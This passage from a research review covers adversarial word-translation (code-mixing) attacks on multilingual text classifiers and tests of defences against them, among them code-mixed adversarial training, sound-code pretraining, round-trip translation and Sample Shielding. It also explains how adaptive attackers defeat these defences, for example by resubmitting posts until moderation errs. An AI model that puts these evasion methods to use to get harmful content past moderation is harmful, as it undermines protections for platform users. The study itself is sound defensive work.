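| None (English only) | 77% | 77% |
| Arabic and Chinese | 72% | 74% |
| French and German | 70% | 74% |
| All four | 70% | 73% |

Going from two languages to four made almost no difference in Mohamed and colleagues' tests, whereas extra languages greatly strengthened Tan and Joty's attack. The two studies used different tasks, models and methods. Mohamed and colleagues made one mixture per question without looking at the model's answers, so the extra languages did not give a search more candidates to choose from.

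Their results, like the sentiment scores, therefore measure accuracy on mixed text that nobody selected to cause errors. None of these studies of language models as classifiers searched for the worst mixture, and they tested models from 2023 to 2025, so they provide no estimate of how a frontier model of late 2026 would do under such a search. The 2021 results don't provide one either, because those encoders were much smaller and had a classification layer trained on a single task.

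## Can training or preprocessing make classifiers robust?

Training on mixed-language text makes a classifier only somewhat harder to fool with translations. In the most demanding published test, it raised the accuracy of XLM-R base under the Bumblebee attack from 3.53% to 12.63%. Developers can also preprocess text, for example by translating it into one language, but researchers have tested such preprocessing mainly on attacks that use English synonyms or misspellings.

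### Code-mixed adversarial training

Standard adversarial training runs an attack on every training example and adds the altered versions, with their original labels, to the training data. At the speed of Bumblebee's attack on the XNLI test set, attacking the 392,702 training pairs would take three to five days. The classifier also changes as it learns, so attacks found at the start would soon be out of date.

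Tan and Joty draw replacements at random instead. Their method, code-mixed adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Count how many replacements each embedded language supplied in successful attacks. If Swahili supplied 120 of 1,000, its share is 12%.
2. For each training sentence, draw two languages, using these shares as probabilities. The premise and hypothesis of a pair have separate draws.
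3. Translate the sentence into both languages, align the translations with the original and extract matching phrases, as Bumblebee does.
4. Go through the sentence and replace each phrase with probability 0.5.
5. Make nine mixed versions of each example in this way, and add them to the English originals.
6. Train the classifier on the enlarged set once.

The enlarged set is ten times the size of the original, so one pass through it takes about 60,000 steps, as many as the undefended classifier needed for its ten passes through the English data. This count excludes translation and alignment, but each sentence needs to be aligned with only two languages, and the nine versions share the result. Generating the examples also requires no queries to the classifier.

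One training sentence reads "Not much has sich innerhalb des Jahrzehnts verändert", where the German means "changed within the decade". Another, "because a lot trong số họ are are similar", repeats "are", probably because of an aligner error.

The method doesn't search for sentences that mislead the classifier, or check whether the mixed sentences it produces do. Most of them probably don't, since random replacement did far less damage to XLM-R base than Bumblebee did. Tan and Joty rely on the number and variety of examples to make up for this. The language shares also seem to come from attacks on the XNLI test set, which leaks a little information about the test set into training, though the shares are only 14 proportions and can't reveal much about individual pairs.

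### Stored attacks and new attacks

Tan and Joty compared this training with two alternatives: English examples alone, and English examples plus whole-sentence translations into the same sampled languages. The "stored" attacks are sentences that Bumblebee had already found against the English-only classifier. For the "new" attacks, they ran Bumblebee again on each classifier. These are the accuracies of XLM-R base:

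| Test | English only | Full translations | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, average of 15 languages | 74.06% | 77.25% | 77.10% |
| Stored attacks, 14 embedded languages | 3.53% | 29.44% | 50.21% |
| New attack, 14 embedded languages | 3.53% | 7.04% | 12.63% |
| New attack, Swahili | 38.54% | 50.53% | 58.58% |
| New attack, Hindi and Urdu | 29.12% | 40.63% | 48.20% |
| New attack, Filipino | 36.96% | 44.37% | 49.14% |
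| New attack, Indonesian and Filipino | 24.83% | 33.23% | 38.16% |

Training on mixed text changed which sentences cause errors, but when Bumblebee searched again, it found new sentences that caused errors for most of the test pairs. The training seems to recover most of the lost accuracy when tested on stored attacks, but Bumblebee selected those sentences because they caused errors in a different classifier.

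Accuracy on the stored sentences is only an upper limit on accuracy against the worst mixture, because the attack may use other sentences. A defence tested only on stored attacks may therefore have no effect against an attacker who can query the defended classifier.

A defence can score well on stored attacks while making a classifier worse. Tan and Joty also tried domain adversarial training, which penalises an encoder when a second network can tell what kind of data its vectors came from. The resulting classifier got 33.45% of the stored attacks right, more than the one trained on translations. But its accuracy was only 51.86% without an attack and 16.02% under a new attack with Swahili, less than half the score of the undefended classifier.

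The training on mixed text helped against new attacks, and the gains are more useful when the attack uses one or two languages, as a real bilingual writer would. With Swahili, accuracy rose by 20 points. Training on full translations alone produced 12 of those points, and about 60% of the gain in the other three tests with one or two languages. Much of the benefit seems to come simply from training on the task in other languages. A developer who has translations but no reliable aligner could still get that part of the benefit.

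Neither kind of training lowered accuracy on unattacked text, although adversarial training often does. But the published figures are averages over 15 languages, so accuracy in English could have dropped slightly.

One reason for caution is that Bumblebee, which made the attacks in these tests, uses the same aligner and phrase-extraction method that produced the training sentences. A classifier could learn that 的 often stands for "the" in such sentences, which would help it against Bumblebee but not against a better translation. Attacking the trained classifier with PolyGloss, which uses dictionaries, would give some idea of how much this matters.

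### Languages left out of the training

Filipino and Indonesian did not appear in the entailment training and belong to the Austronesian family, which includes no XNLI language. Training on mixed text still raised accuracy by 12 points with Filipino and 13 with both languages. Tan and Joty take this as a sign that the classifier's representations had become less dependent on the language and did not merely fit the languages of the attack.

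That is plausible, and the result is better evidence than their plots of sentence vectors. However, XLM-R's pretraining data included both languages, so this does not test languages new to the model. A simpler explanation is that a classifier often trained on sentences with half their words replaced may learn to rely on whatever English remains. This would help against any embedded language, even if the model had learned nothing about it. Replacing the same words with nonsense would distinguish the two explanations. If the trained classifier did as well on nonsense as on Filipino, it would not be using the Filipino words.

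### Pretraining on synthetic mixed text

In *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, Birshert and Artemova used mixed-language text earlier in training. They took English travel requests and, for each word that had an aligned translation, substituted the translation with probability 0.5, mixing in one language at a time. Six languages gave them 29,304 sentences. They hid some of the words, trained mBERT and XLM-R to predict them, and then trained the models to recognise intents and fill slots. The mixed sentences need no intent or slot labels, and generating them doesn't require a trained classifier.

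They tested the defence on their own word-translation attacks. Under both attacks, the share of requests interpreted entirely correctly roughly doubled for models trained only on English requests and rose by about 15% in relative terms for models trained on all seven languages. The absolute gains are small. Applied to the averages without the defence, these increases mean a rise under the word-level attack from 5% to about 10% for the English-only models and from 14% to about 16% for the seven-language models.

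Most of the improvement was in slots. Intent recognition improved slightly for some languages but worsened slightly for Chinese and Japanese. Without an attack, the pretraining had almost no effect on the models trained on all seven languages. Birshert and Artemova don't state explicitly whether they reran the attacks on the defended models, so the modest gains may be partly gains against stored attacks.

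Training on real mixed-language text might work better. Sheth and colleagues cite one study in which models pretrained on large collections of real Hindi–English text outperformed mBERT and XLM-R, and another in which natural mixed text worked better than synthetic text for adapting mBERT. But these results are for ordinary tasks without an attacker.

### Training with the sound of words

People who write Hindi in Latin letters spell the same word in many ways, and an attacker can use this. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* describes a defence based on SOUNDEX, a method for indexing names by sound. SOUNDEX keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "movie" and "moovee" both become M100. The defence places each word's code after the word and pretrains BERT to predict hidden words and codes from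 the rest, so the model learns which spellings stand for the same word.

The study tested both stored and new attacks, which replaced groups of letters with others that sound similar. These are the accuracies of BERT on Hindi–English sentiment:

| Additional pretraining | No attack | Stored attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.87% | 37.93% | 37.93% |
| Mixed text | 68.64% | 57.54% | 41.16% |
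| Mixed text with sound codes | 70.36% | 63.01% | 62.50% |

Pretraining on mixed text alone raised accuracy by 20 points on stored attacks but only 3 on new ones. Adding sound codes increased the gain to about 25 points on both, so a defence can still work against new attacks. The gain was smaller with RoBERTa, another English model, whose accuracy under a new attack rose from 38.32% to 51.35%.

This defence works well because the attack roughly preserves what the codes record, which a translation usually doesn't. "Friend" has the code F653, while "yar", a Hindi word for "friend", has Y600, the same code as "year". The surrounding words can help the model distinguish "yar" from "year", but the code doesn't connect "yar" with "friend". SOUNDEX also can't encode Devanagari, and it ignores digits, so "W8" for "wait" becomes W000. The defence should help with the respellings in AdvCodeMix, but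 there is little reason to expect it to help much with its translations.

### Translating the input

The most direct preprocessing step is to translate the whole text into one language. A good translation system would turn "We didn't know where les gens allaient" into "We didn't know where the people were going", and the classifier would receive an ordinary English sentence. Nobody seems to have tested this on a word-translation attack.

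The translator, like the classifier, may handle mixed text poorly. Sheth and colleagues give an example of a translation system that invents content when given a sentence in Bengali, Hindi and English. If the translator treats the Hindi word "use" as the English one, the classifier doesn't receive the original and can't correct the mistake. An attacker who can query the whole system can also search for mixtures that the translator gets wrong. In moderation, a mistranslated insult may be enough to let a post through.

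Round-trip translation, a related defence, translates a text into another language and back in the hope of removing the attacker's odd word choices. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen tried it on six English attacks against BERT that used synonyms and misspellings in film reviews. On average, over 66% of the altered reviews no longer fooled the classifier after a round trip through at least one of Spanish, German and French. That figure overstates how well the defence would work in practice, because a platform would not know which of the three languages to trust. In a separate comparison, about half of TextFooler's altered texts still fooled the classifier after a round trip through any single language.

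The defence is also easy to get around if the attacker knows about it. Bhandari and Chen changed three of the attacks to accept a replacement only if the text still misleads BERT after round-trip translation. The adapted attacks succeeded 60% to 75% as often as the originals, and every successful text survived the translations it had been checked against. With TextFooler, 67% to 74% of the successful texts also survived translation through a language that the attacker had not checked.

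Both directions of translation can introduce errors into ordinary texts too. *destroR* uses round-trip translation as an attack, translating Bangla posts into English and back to see whether sentiment classifiers change their answers. A defender would therefore have to measure how many correct decisions become wrong after the round trip. *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) applies the defence to prompts meant to make a language model comply with harmful requests. It checked the effect on harmless input only with school mathematics problems, which are little help in predicting the effect on slang or insults in two languages.

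### Sample Shielding

In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) propose Sample Shielding, a defence that needs no training or translator. It draws many random samples from a text, each containing 30% of the text's words or sentences. It then classifies every sample and takes a majority vote.

Voting over samples depends on the attacker changing few words. A 30% sample leaves out any given word with probability 0.7, so it misses all m changed words with a probability of about 0.7^m. That is 70% for one changed word, 34% for three and under 3% for ten. The vote can still be correct when many samples contain changed words, but it should work much less well against an attack with no perturbation limit, such as Bumblebee.

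Rusert and Srinivasan tested only English synonym and spelling attacks, under three assumptions about the attacker. The results for BERT on long film reviews under TextFooler, with samples of words, were:

| Attacker | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the defence | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Practises on a private copy of the defended classifier, then submits once | 85% | 80% |
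| Succeeds as soon as the defended copy errs | 81% | 18% |

Without the defence, BERT scored 91.3% on unaltered reviews and 1% under attack. The gap between 80% and 18% comes from the random samples. While searching, the attack often finds a text that the classifier gets wrong with one set of samples, but the website draws a new set and usually gets the text right. But an attacker who can submit the same post repeatedly gets a new set of samples each time. A text that passes one time in ten would more likely than not get through within seven attempts, unless the site stores its first decision.

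The defence needs 30 to 100 classifications per text in these tests. Each sample also leaves out most of the words, which matters more for short texts. A sample of the nine-word XNLI hypothesis would keep two or three words, and 70% of samples of "There is no one who can help me" would lose "no". Rusert and Srinivasan did not test entailment or very short texts, and they expect accuracy could drop there.

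### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, defend a detector of machine-written text by training it together with an attacker. At each step, the attacker replaces important words until the detector misclassifies the text, restores the original words where replacing them was unnecessary, and passes the result to the detector as a training example. The attacks therefore adapt as the detector improves, which Tan and Joty's random sampling cannot guarantee.

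Across 16 kinds of attack, altered texts fooled the trained detector 5.53% of the time on average, only slightly less often than they fooled the best earlier defence. Ten of the 16 attacks don't use the detector's output, so the average could be low even if the detector is weak against a search that does, such as Bumblebee's. During training, the attacker alters only machine-written texts, so the detector could learn to treat strange words as a sign of machine writing. It could then score well on these tests and still wrongly label the writing of people who mix languages as machine-written.

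*destroR* (2025) trained five kinds of Bangla sentiment classifier on altered texts. Training on examples from all its attack families made every attack less successful, but those attacks used paraphrases, round-trip translations and Bangla replacement words. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarial training often doesn't protect against attacks left out of the training, so these gains may not extend to translated words.

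Another recent approach adds noise to a text, or masks some of its words, and has a model restore it before classification. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists three such defences for text classifiers and calls their reported gains unaudited because it found no published attack designed to defeat any of them. Until someone runs such an attack, their robustness is about as uncertain as that of a classifier tested only against stored attacks.

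### The effect on ordinary bilingual writing

A defence that treated mixed language as suspicious would stop many attacks, but it would also harm ordinary users by adding to the wrong flags and delays that Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues found for Tamil–English posts. Code-mixed adversarial training is better in this respect. Each mixed sentence keeps the label of its original, so the training doesn't teach the classifier to treat mixing itself as evidence. However, the training uses artificial mixtures, and Tan and Joty did not test it on real posts.

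*Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) introduces ToxGate, a system for ordinary posts that learns when to trust scores from an English toxicity tool, a tool for Indian languages and a set of rules. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, 88.3% of the posts that ToxGate ranked in the riskiest tenth were abusive, compared with 84.6% for a plain encoder. Across all settings, the improvement was only from 93.0% to 94.5%. These results show better sorting of real mixed-language posts, but they don't measure robustness to an attack that searches for word replacements to fool the classifier.

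Tan and Joty point out that training that helps a classifier understand bilingual writers could also help censors find people who mix languages to get past censorship.
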